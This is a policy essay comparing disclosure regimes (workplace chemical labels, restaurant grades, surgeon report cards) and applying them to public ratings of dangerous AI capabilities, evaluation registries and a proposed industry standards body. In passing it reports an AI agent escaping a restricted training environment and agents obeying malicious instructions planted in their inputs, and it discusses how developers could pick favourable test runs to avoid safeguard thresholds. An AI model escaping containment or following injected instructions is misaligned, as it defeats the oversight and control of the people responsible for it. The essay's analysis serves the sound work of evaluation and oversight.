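Scandals preceded the trial registers, the emissions reforms and the nuclear inspections, but the American crash tests began without one. A scandal can also produce a weak rule. After Milwaukee's water was contaminated, Congress ordered reports that customers could barely use. The response to a scandal depends partly on whether somebody has a good plan ready. European officials had been working on a road test for four years when the Volkswagen story broke.

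A gatekeeper is someone whose approval a firm needs, such as a journal editor or a regulator that licenses new cars. A gatekeeper has power only if firms cannot go to another one. European carmakers could choose which country approved their cars, and bond issuers could choose their rating agency. Crash testers were never gatekeepers, because carmakers could still sell a car that received one star.

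Testing products without the manufacturer's consent worked for cars and their exhaust emissions. It did not work for drug trials or reactors, where the company controls the evidence. Anyone can also buy cigarettes and test them, but that did not help smokers while the standard test measured the wrong thing.

Legal compulsion was neither necessary nor enough to overcome resistance. Euro NCAP changed European cars without legal power over carmakers, while many drug companies ignored the 1997 law that required them to register trials.

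Volvo helped weaken carmakers' resistance to safety ratings in Europe when it broke with its competitors and earned four stars, but American carmakers kept attacking the US programme even when their own results were good. Competition can make a bad measure worse, as when cigarette makers competed to advertise less tar.

Companies sometimes accept a single rule to avoid having to follow several different ones. That preference helped bring about the 2007 law on drug trials. It can also protect a bad rule, and Philip Morris appealed to it when defending the misleading cigarette test.

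None of these six pressures was present in every success, and each was present in at least one failure. In every success, however, a company that refused to cooperate either lost something it could not easily get elsewhere or received a bad score anyway. This finding is partly circular, because a scheme that companies could safely ignore would not have counted as a success.

A few chosen cases cannot settle which pressures matter most. Six explanations that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only eight rows. The cases are also well known, so the list probably omits industries that quietly blocked a rating before it began. The cases are not independent either. For example, Public Citizen criticised the American crash test and petitioned for the chemical rule.

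### How chemical makers came to want a federal rule

In the early 1970s, many American workers did not know what chemicals they were handling. O'Reilly's *Worker "Right to Know" in 30-Year Retrospect* cites a federal survey of 4,636 workplaces in which 70 percent of the chemical mixtures were trade-name products with unknown ingredients. When officials asked what was in the products, suppliers claimed about a third of the chemicals as trade secrets.

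O'Reilly was a lawyer on the industry's side of the negotiations from 1978. He traces the campaign for a "right to know" to a Californian pesticide plant, where workers talking about their families found that several of them could not conceive or had lost children to stillbirth. They asked their employer for information about the pesticide but did not get it. Their union then asked its branches around the country to press for access to chemical data, and the labour movement began to seek state laws.

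The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, started work on a national rule in 1977. Chemical and oil companies objected to revealing their formulas and to the cost of labelling every refinery pipe, since a pipe's contents can change. O'Reilly recalls that his own side had almost no interest in compromise. It stood to gain from delay because the 1980 election might bring in a friendlier government.

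Ronald Reagan's election led OSHA to withdraw its proposed hazard communication standard. OSHA published the proposal on 16 January 1981, four days before Reagan became president, and withdrew it 27 days after publication. Robert Roland, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had told the Reagan administration that the rule would be "enormously expensive and unnecessarily burdensome", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Hazard Communication Standard Quotes*.

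The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Chemical Hazards to Reduce Workplace Health and Safety Risks* explains that the unions went back to the states because the industry had won in Washington. By the time OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) set out the final rule, about twelve states and six local governments had laws on identifying hazardous substances, and about thirteen more states had considered bills. The laws differed in the chemicals they covered and the labels and training they required. A company selling the same solvent in twelve states might need several labels, and might have to change them whenever another state passed a law. The paint makers' association said its members faced the threat of "50 different chemical hazard warning systems".

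Roland's association had changed its position by the end of OSHA's 1982 hearings and told the agency that the evidence had confirmed the need for an effective federal standard. The oil industry's association and the National Association of Manufacturers also supported one.

The rule they supported was much less strict than the one they had fought. It required chemical makers to assess the hazards of their products, label the containers and send business customers a safety data sheet. Employers had to pass the information on and train their staff. But the rule no longer required labels on pipes, and it let chemical makers decide for themselves which products were hazardous and how to word the warnings. They could also keep an ingredient's identity secret from workers, although a health professional could obtain it by explaining the need in writing and promising confidentiality. In an emergency,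 a doctor treating a patient could get it without those formalities.

We therefore cannot say exactly how much of the industry's change of mind came from the wish for a single rule. O'Reilly, who was there, says companies accepted a federal rule because state and local laws were spreading. Some manufacturers had another reason to accept one, because they bought chemicals themselves. Boeing told OSHA that market pressure was a "cumbersome and ineffective" way to get hazard information from suppliers.

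Master Chemical, one of the few opponents, already tested its products for toxicity and gave customers detailed labels. It argued that a compulsory rule would take away the advantage it had earned. A company that discloses voluntarily may prefer that its competitors don't. OSHA rejected the argument because many other firms did much less, and customers had not been able to make them do more.

The federal rule overrode state laws only where it applied. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that the rule displaced New Jersey's workplace chemicals law in manufacturing but not in other industries, according to ELR's *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985). Unions had sued because the rule covered only manufacturing and replaced some stronger state laws. They won wider coverage, and OSHA (1987) extended the rule to every employer whose workers were exposed to hazardous chemicals.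 State laws had given the industry a reason to negotiate, but workers in some states lost part of the protection those laws had provided.

### Los Angeles restaurant grades

The effect of publishing ratings is easier to measure with restaurant grades, because Los Angeles County was already inspecting its restaurants when it began showing customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens over three nights. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998.

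Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than they would have with a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. To check whether scores had risen because inspectors became more lenient, they examined hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

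Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between restaurants that had to display it and those that could choose. This looks like the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, except that restaurants had not advertised their scores before the county supplied a standard card. Restaurants that could choose may also have expected their city to require display soon, and most cities did require it.

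The finding on illness became the best-known evidence that a simple public grade can protect people's health. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates they examined over introducing grades elsewhere. They had wanted to build on it in a trial in Seattle, but it did not hold up when they examined the Californian data more closely.

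Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that food-related admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994, well before the cards were introduced. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California, and admissions fell as it faded. If, for example, admissions fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and the surrounding counties but did not change in the north, comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state would make the cards look effective even if they had done nothing.

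Ho and colleagues tested this by applying the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, and found nearly the same "effect" there. They also found a problem in Jin and Leslie's statistical model. It used admissions for other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, but assumed that these followed the same trend as food-related admissions in the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and removed that assumption, the effect disappeared.

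Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The original conclusion could still hold only if the cards had also prevented illness in counties that did not introduce them. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether the cards could have done this across the whole region at once.

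Ho and colleagues make the stronger argument, because neighbouring counties that shared the outbreak are the natural comparison. Their work shows that the Los Angeles hospital data are not good evidence of a health benefit, but it does not show that grades are useless. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

New York City later introduced grades too. Its rate of salmonella infections then fell by 5.3 percent a year compared with the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This is encouraging, but it comes from one city, where something else could have changed at the same time.

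Higher scores may not always mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project notes evidence that inspectors have become more lenient and cites Ho's earlier findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing each hospital's or surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. The aim was to help patients find good surgeons and give the others a reason to improve. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by operating on healthier patients.

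A hypothetical surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1 percent risk of dying from the operation, and twenty are very ill and have a 10 percent risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the twenty sickest, the published death rate falls from 2.8 percent to 1 percent with no improvement in skill. If those twenty have a 15 percent risk of dying without the operation, an average of three of them will die instead of two, which raises total deaths among the 100 patients from 2.8 to 3.8.

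The official figures were adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the statistics miss. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied national records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. They found that doctors and hospitals in the two states became more selective about which patients they treated. The report cards also improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, particularly the sicker ones. Severely ill patients had fewer bypass operations and received less effective treatments instead.

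They limit their conclusion to the short run. Better risk adjustment could reduce the incentive to avoid sick patients, and hospitals might take years to improve their surgery. Still, the early results were worse than if nobody had read the ratings, because the report cards changed behaviour in ways that harmed some patients.

A rating is harder to game when the tester sets the conditions, or when the firm cannot avoid difficult cases without losing a lot of business. A carmaker can design a car for a particular crash, but it cannot choose the dummy or the wall. Surgeons had some control over the difficulty of their test because they could avoid difficult cases.

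### When people use a rating and firms respond

Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routine decisions of both recipients and companies. Recipients have to use the information in choices they already make, such as where to eat, and companies have to notice those choices and respond by reducing the hazard.

A grade in a restaurant window meets the first condition well. People see it when they are deciding whether to go in, understand it without training, and can usually find another restaurant nearby. The owner sees the effect in that day's sales and can clean the kitchen within a week. By contrast, an annual report on tap water arrives when customers have no decision to make, and most of them cannot switch suppliers.

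Ho and colleagues point out that *Full Disclosure* relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence when it presented restaurant grades as a model. Losing the illness finding weakens that example but does not refute the theory, which is about what customers and restaurants do. The findings that customers spent more at A-grade restaurants and that scores rose still stand, but we lack good evidence that the higher scores prevented illness.

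The chemical rule was supposed to help workers protect themselves, but their employers seem to have made more use of it. Workers could understand only about 60 percent of the information in the data sheets, according to surveys cited by the Transparency Policy Project, and often made little use of what they did understand. Employers could use the sheets when ordering supplies, and GAO's *Employers' Experiences in Complying With the Hazard Communication Standard* (1992) reports that about 30 percent of those who appeared to follow the rule had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of a data sheet.

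Employers reported that figure themselves, and it leaves out those who were not complying. GAO's *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991) put noncompliant employers at 52 percent of those in the industries it surveyed. It also cites a check of 196 data sheets, most of which were incomplete or inadequate, especially on health hazards. After the rule had existed for nearly 25 years, O'Reilly found no data showing that it had reduced illness, although cancers can take decades to appear and many of the factories had closed.

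People can also see a rating and hardly act on it. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards had only a minimal effect on whether patients chose better nursing homes. School grades affected nearby house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades changed from year to year partly by chance, which gave parents good reason to pay less attention to them.

New York's surgeons did respond to their ratings, so Fung, Graham and Weil's second condition needs to be stricter. It should require that firms find it easier to reduce the hazard than to improve the score in some other way. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2005), Leslie warned that health insurers given a similar grade might pursue a high one even if the grade measured the wrong things. Diners mostly agree that they want a clean kitchen, but Leslie doubted that one insurer grade would suit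 everybody, since some people want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price.

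## How do AI developers stand towards common ratings of dangerous capability?

By December 2026 the leading AI developers were letting outsiders test their models, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body. But the developers had not agreed to a published ranking of models by dangerous capability. Accepting tests commits a company to much less than accepting a ranking, because the company may still control which results are published and whether anyone can compare them with a competitor's. American utilities let INPO grade their nuclear plants on similar terms.

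### One danger, several thresholds

Developers' published accounts of dangerous capabilities are hard to compare. For example, the safety frameworks that four large developers had in force in early 2025 each described the dangerous level of cyberattack capability differently.

| Developer | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Remove obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
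| Google DeepMind | Cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of about ten |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold, only a promise to study the question further |

A model that does most of a skilled hacker's work but still needs the hacker could cut the cost of an attack tenfold and cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing Meta's. If both companies built such a model, only Google DeepMind would announce a dangerous capability. OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", for a model that can on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems.

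Developers also test their models differently. They commonly use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, but they have used different sets of exercises and allowed different numbers of attempts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each exercise on any one attempt, it will score about 10 percent if the tester allows one attempt per exercise, and about 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²) if the tester allows twelve and counts any success.

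OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to elicit its capabilities and the checks on the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply to different organisations' products. If every developer disclosed these details, readers could see why two models' scores differ, but ranking the models would still require running the same test on all of them.

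### Reasons for holding results back

Developers mostly give reasons for withholding particular information, and the main reason is competition. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

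METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The competitive argument is strongest for research methods, which a rival could copy, and weaker for scores. A competitor can't work out how to train a similar model just from knowing that it broke into a test network. But a score does show how far ahead or behind a company is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress and acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

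Critics attribute other motives to the developers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, suggested that developers fear legal liability. That is an inference from what companies publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not give liability as a reason in any of their statements described here.

### Grades from outside

Outsiders already publish several comparisons of AI companies and models, but the two that most resemble consumer ratings measure something other than dangerous capability.

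The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The grades cover companies' conduct, such as their risk assessments, their safety frameworks and what they tell the public, so a company with the most dangerous model could earn the best grade if it handled that model carefully. The index is useful for judging management, much as INPO's grades are, but it does not show which model would most help an attacker.

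MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, came closer to a crash-test rating with AILuminate, which it launched in December 2024. The benchmark sends each chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and defamation, and counts the unacceptable answers. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. The five grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent". To be rated "Very Good", a model must give unacceptable answers less than half as often as a set of reference models.

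One of AILuminate's twelve categories covers weapons of mass destruction. But AILuminate tests whether a model will answer a request, not how much its best answer would help, which is what a dangerous capability evaluation tests. A very capable model that reliably refuses can get a high grade but become dangerous if somebody finds a way around its refusals. A weak model that answers everything will get a low grade even if its advice on weapons is useless.

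METR measures models' abilities and can test any model on public sale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR staff report on public models' ability to speed up AI research and warn that this ability is becoming harder to measure. Developers can't prevent such tests of released models, just as carmakers couldn't stop testers from buying cars. But testers need a company's permission to test models it uses only internally.

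### What government testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, used to withhold the names of the advanced models it tested. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours. It began naming models in November 2024, when it and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports compared the new model with earlier ones.

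The institute published its most striking results so far for named models on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strengthened defences and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyberattacks.

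The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the testers intended. Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a test of ability, because it shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its refusals. The extra access is a more serious problem, because it makes it harder to tell how the models would do against the network as designed.

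The result also doesn't rank OpenAI against its competitors. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the institute's test networks, but that network was smaller and weakly defended. To find out which company's model is better at hacking, someone would have to run both on the same network with the same tools and budget. The institute has the networks to do this, and it has shown that it will publish an alarming result and name the model.

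In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test the models of five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the British institute has improved its systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse.

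The agreements have produced much less for the public to read. The clearest examples are the two joint reports of late 2024. Otherwise, people depend largely on what developers choose to put in their system cards. CAISI has been more forthcoming about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with named American ones, which found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in material they were working with. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and did not need the company's permission.

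That comparison shows that a government body can rank named models. Developers and foreign governments might still distrust the ranking, because the agency depends on American companies' goodwill for early access to their models and works for a government that wants those companies to win.

### The planned standards authority

AI developers' public position changed considerably in the summer of 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of brokers. It would test the most powerful models before release and, Constantin reports, could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

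Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

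By late September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order for it did not win enough support inside the administration.

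A detailed summary of the plan appeared on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model is deployed
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how they should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certify independent auditors

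The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. CAISI already runs some, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex ones. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

These four functions do not include publishing a ranking. The authority might make one easier, because auditors using a single standard would produce comparable results. But it could also perform all four functions and keep every score private, as INPO does.

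It is also uncertain which models would need evaluation, since the authority would set the criteria. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round, although 李 notes that the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. A ranking without them would leave out models that users can run on their own computers, where the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw access.

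Stan points out that nobody has specified what powers the authority would have to enforce its standards. This is the weakest part of the plan as reported. Brokers must belong to FINRA by law, but no law would require AI companies to join the authority. A company could leave after a bad result and keep selling its model. Customers or insurers might punish it for leaving, but no arrangement for this has been reported.

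### Who objects, and to what

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised President Trump against the body. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also opposed an earlier idea for a public-private regulator, and their opposition reportedly stalled it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

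Huang's publicly stated objection is to the warnings behind these proposals. At a conference on 14 September he called predictions of disaster "irresponsible" and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Even if he is right about extinction, that is no reason not to measure a model's ability to break into computer networks, which can be tested directly.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view, the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Others in the industry also worry that the authority could become a barrier to smaller competitors, particularly developers of open models.

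Critics interpret the big companies' motives as a wish to shut out competitors. Standards that take a large legal and testing staff to satisfy would favour large companies even if the people who set them up didn't intend this. Leaving smaller developers out of the first round reduces their costs, but also gives them little say in standards that may bind them later.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new body.

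### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union make developers disclose more about severe risks, but none of them creates a public ranking.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. It may redact trade secrets or information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

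This resembles the American rule on tap water more than the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, because the public gets a document from every company but has no easy way to compare them.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a common method. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code of practice that spells out the duties, developers send their full reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. Officials may therefore be able to compare models in ways the public cannot. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

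In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from deploying a model until they complied. The bill provides for both standardised and classified tests, so even a compulsory federal programme might not give the public a score. 李 reports that Congress made slow progress on AI legislation before the November 2026 elections and that the White House was not pressing for new rules.

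### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Developers came closest to offering the public a shared number in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester calculates it by giving the model text it has not seen and checking how much probability the model assigned to each successive word fragment. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

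Pachocki argued on 22 November that perplexity could be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

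OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits on AI capability on 30 November, arguing that they would keep cautious developers from being left behind. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent got out of a restricted training environment, and they said the pause had set the company back against its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

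Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate. But the two companies cannot be ranked by their figures, because each measures its models on its own private code.

A simplified example shows how much the choice of test code can affect a model's loss. Suppose a model predicts routine code perfectly and gives each correct fragment of original code a probability of 0.3. Its loss is the share of original code multiplied by 1.2, the negative logarithm of 0.3. The same model would score 0.72 on one company's code if 60 percent of it were original, and 0.96 on another's if 80 percent were. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement OpenAI reported from GPT-3.5 to the models that solved open problems. Using a common set of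 secret test texts would make the scores comparable, but an independent party would have to hold the texts.

Kaplan's other objections would remain. Developers calculate the loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so the loss doesn't reflect ability gained in that stage. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, yet The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, and fears that a limit on it alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

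Perplexity also measures general ability rather than any particular hazard. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they know about computer security or biology, depending on their later training. Regulators might use perplexity to decide when a model needs closer testing, but a buyer or government that wanted to know which model was most useful to a hacker would still need a hacking test.

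Anthropic has offered other figures, about the company rather than a model. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI also called for evaluators inside the companies, whereas Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves each developer to report its own score.

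## Which of these mechanisms could be applied to AI models?

Outsiders can rate released AI models without the developer's agreement, as crash testers did with cars, and some already do. A public register of tests would also work well for AI models, provided the developer does not hold the test. It is much harder to find a gatekeeper like the medical journals, which could withhold something companies wanted without depriving the public of a product.

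### Picking the best of 27

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, some developers have been able to choose which scores to publish. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions there in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

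The highest score tends to overstate a version's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error. If 27 equally good versions have independent errors, the highest score will average about two standard deviations above their true level.

Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On the site's scale, a 17-point gap means the higher model should win only about 52 percent of votes against the lower one. The margins of error were roughly 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

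Meta's versions were probably not identical, so its choice would also have reflected real differences between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but their affiliation doesn't change the effect of picking the best score.

Developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena, which measures which answers people like, but they may prefer low scores on a test of dangerous capability. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 hacking exercises, its score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the lowest of 27 runs will average about 40 percent. If extra safeguards become compulsory at 45 percent, a developer that publishes only its lowest run will almost always avoid them. A developer that wants to sell the same model to security companies might instead publish its highest run, which will average about 60 percent.

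### A sample registry entry

A developer or tester can prevent this kind of selection by recording the test publicly before the first run. The made-up entry below describes a test of whether a model can attack a company's network.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 1 March 2027, with the first run on 8 March |
| Model | Model X, version 3.1, with its refusals switched off, plus a digital fingerprint of the model file |
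| Tester | An outside laboratory, paid from a common fund |
| Question | Can the model take control of a defended company network without human help? |
| Test | 40 practice networks that the developer has not seen |
| Tools | A command line and standard security software, but no internet access |
| Elicitation | Testers try three sets of instructions on 10 other networks and keep the best; no further training |
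| Attempts | 10 on each network, at a cost of up to $200 each |
| Primary measure | Share of the 400 attempts that succeed |
| Secondary measures | Share of networks that the model breaks into at least once; median cost of a success |
| Meaning of the result | Below 5 percent is evidence against the capability; above 25 percent triggers extra safeguards |
| Reporting date | The day of release or 60 days after the last run, whichever comes first |

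The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can use it to check that the released model is the one that was tested. Chatbot Arena had no such check, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that a ranked model was the one the public could use.

Elicitation and cost matter because testers who make little effort will get a low score that makes the model look safer than it may be. Readers of this entry would know how hard the testers planned to try. The testers can use the 10 extra networks to improve their instructions without practicing on the networks reserved for the real test.

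The primary measure has to be fixed in advance because the same attempts can produce very different headline results depending on the measure. If the model has a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will score about 20 percent on the primary measure. But it has an 89 percent chance of breaking into any given network at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so it would be expected to break into about 36 of the 40 networks. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the second figure. The registry would stop the developer from choosing a measure after seeing both results, though it would not settle which measure is better.

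Secrecy is a smaller problem here than it was for drug companies, because the entry reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. It does reveal that a new model is coming, so the registry could hide the model's name until release, as long as the entry itself, with its date and reporting deadline, was visible from the start.

Advance registration is harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials. A developer can secretly run a hacking test overnight and decide from the score whether to register it the next morning, which a drug company cannot do with a large trial. Requiring developers to register every internal test would not help much, because they test models constantly during training and nobody outside the company could count the runs.

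An outside tester should therefore keep the exercises and register every model it receives. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, with no withdrawals, and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already have tests and early access to models, so they could start such a register if developers agreed. California's law requires a summary of risk assessments when a developer releases a model, but by then the developer knows the results, so the law is not a substitute for the register.

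### Reporting how a test was done

A registry would show that a test took place, but readers also need a proper account of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, revised after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how well the model did, what they compared it with, and how the developer interpreted the results. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a report doesn't normally have to meet all 28.

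To earn full marks on one of STREAM's criteria, a developer must state which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test. In one invented example, novices score 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower is unlikely to have expert-level skill, and one that scores higher needs more testing.

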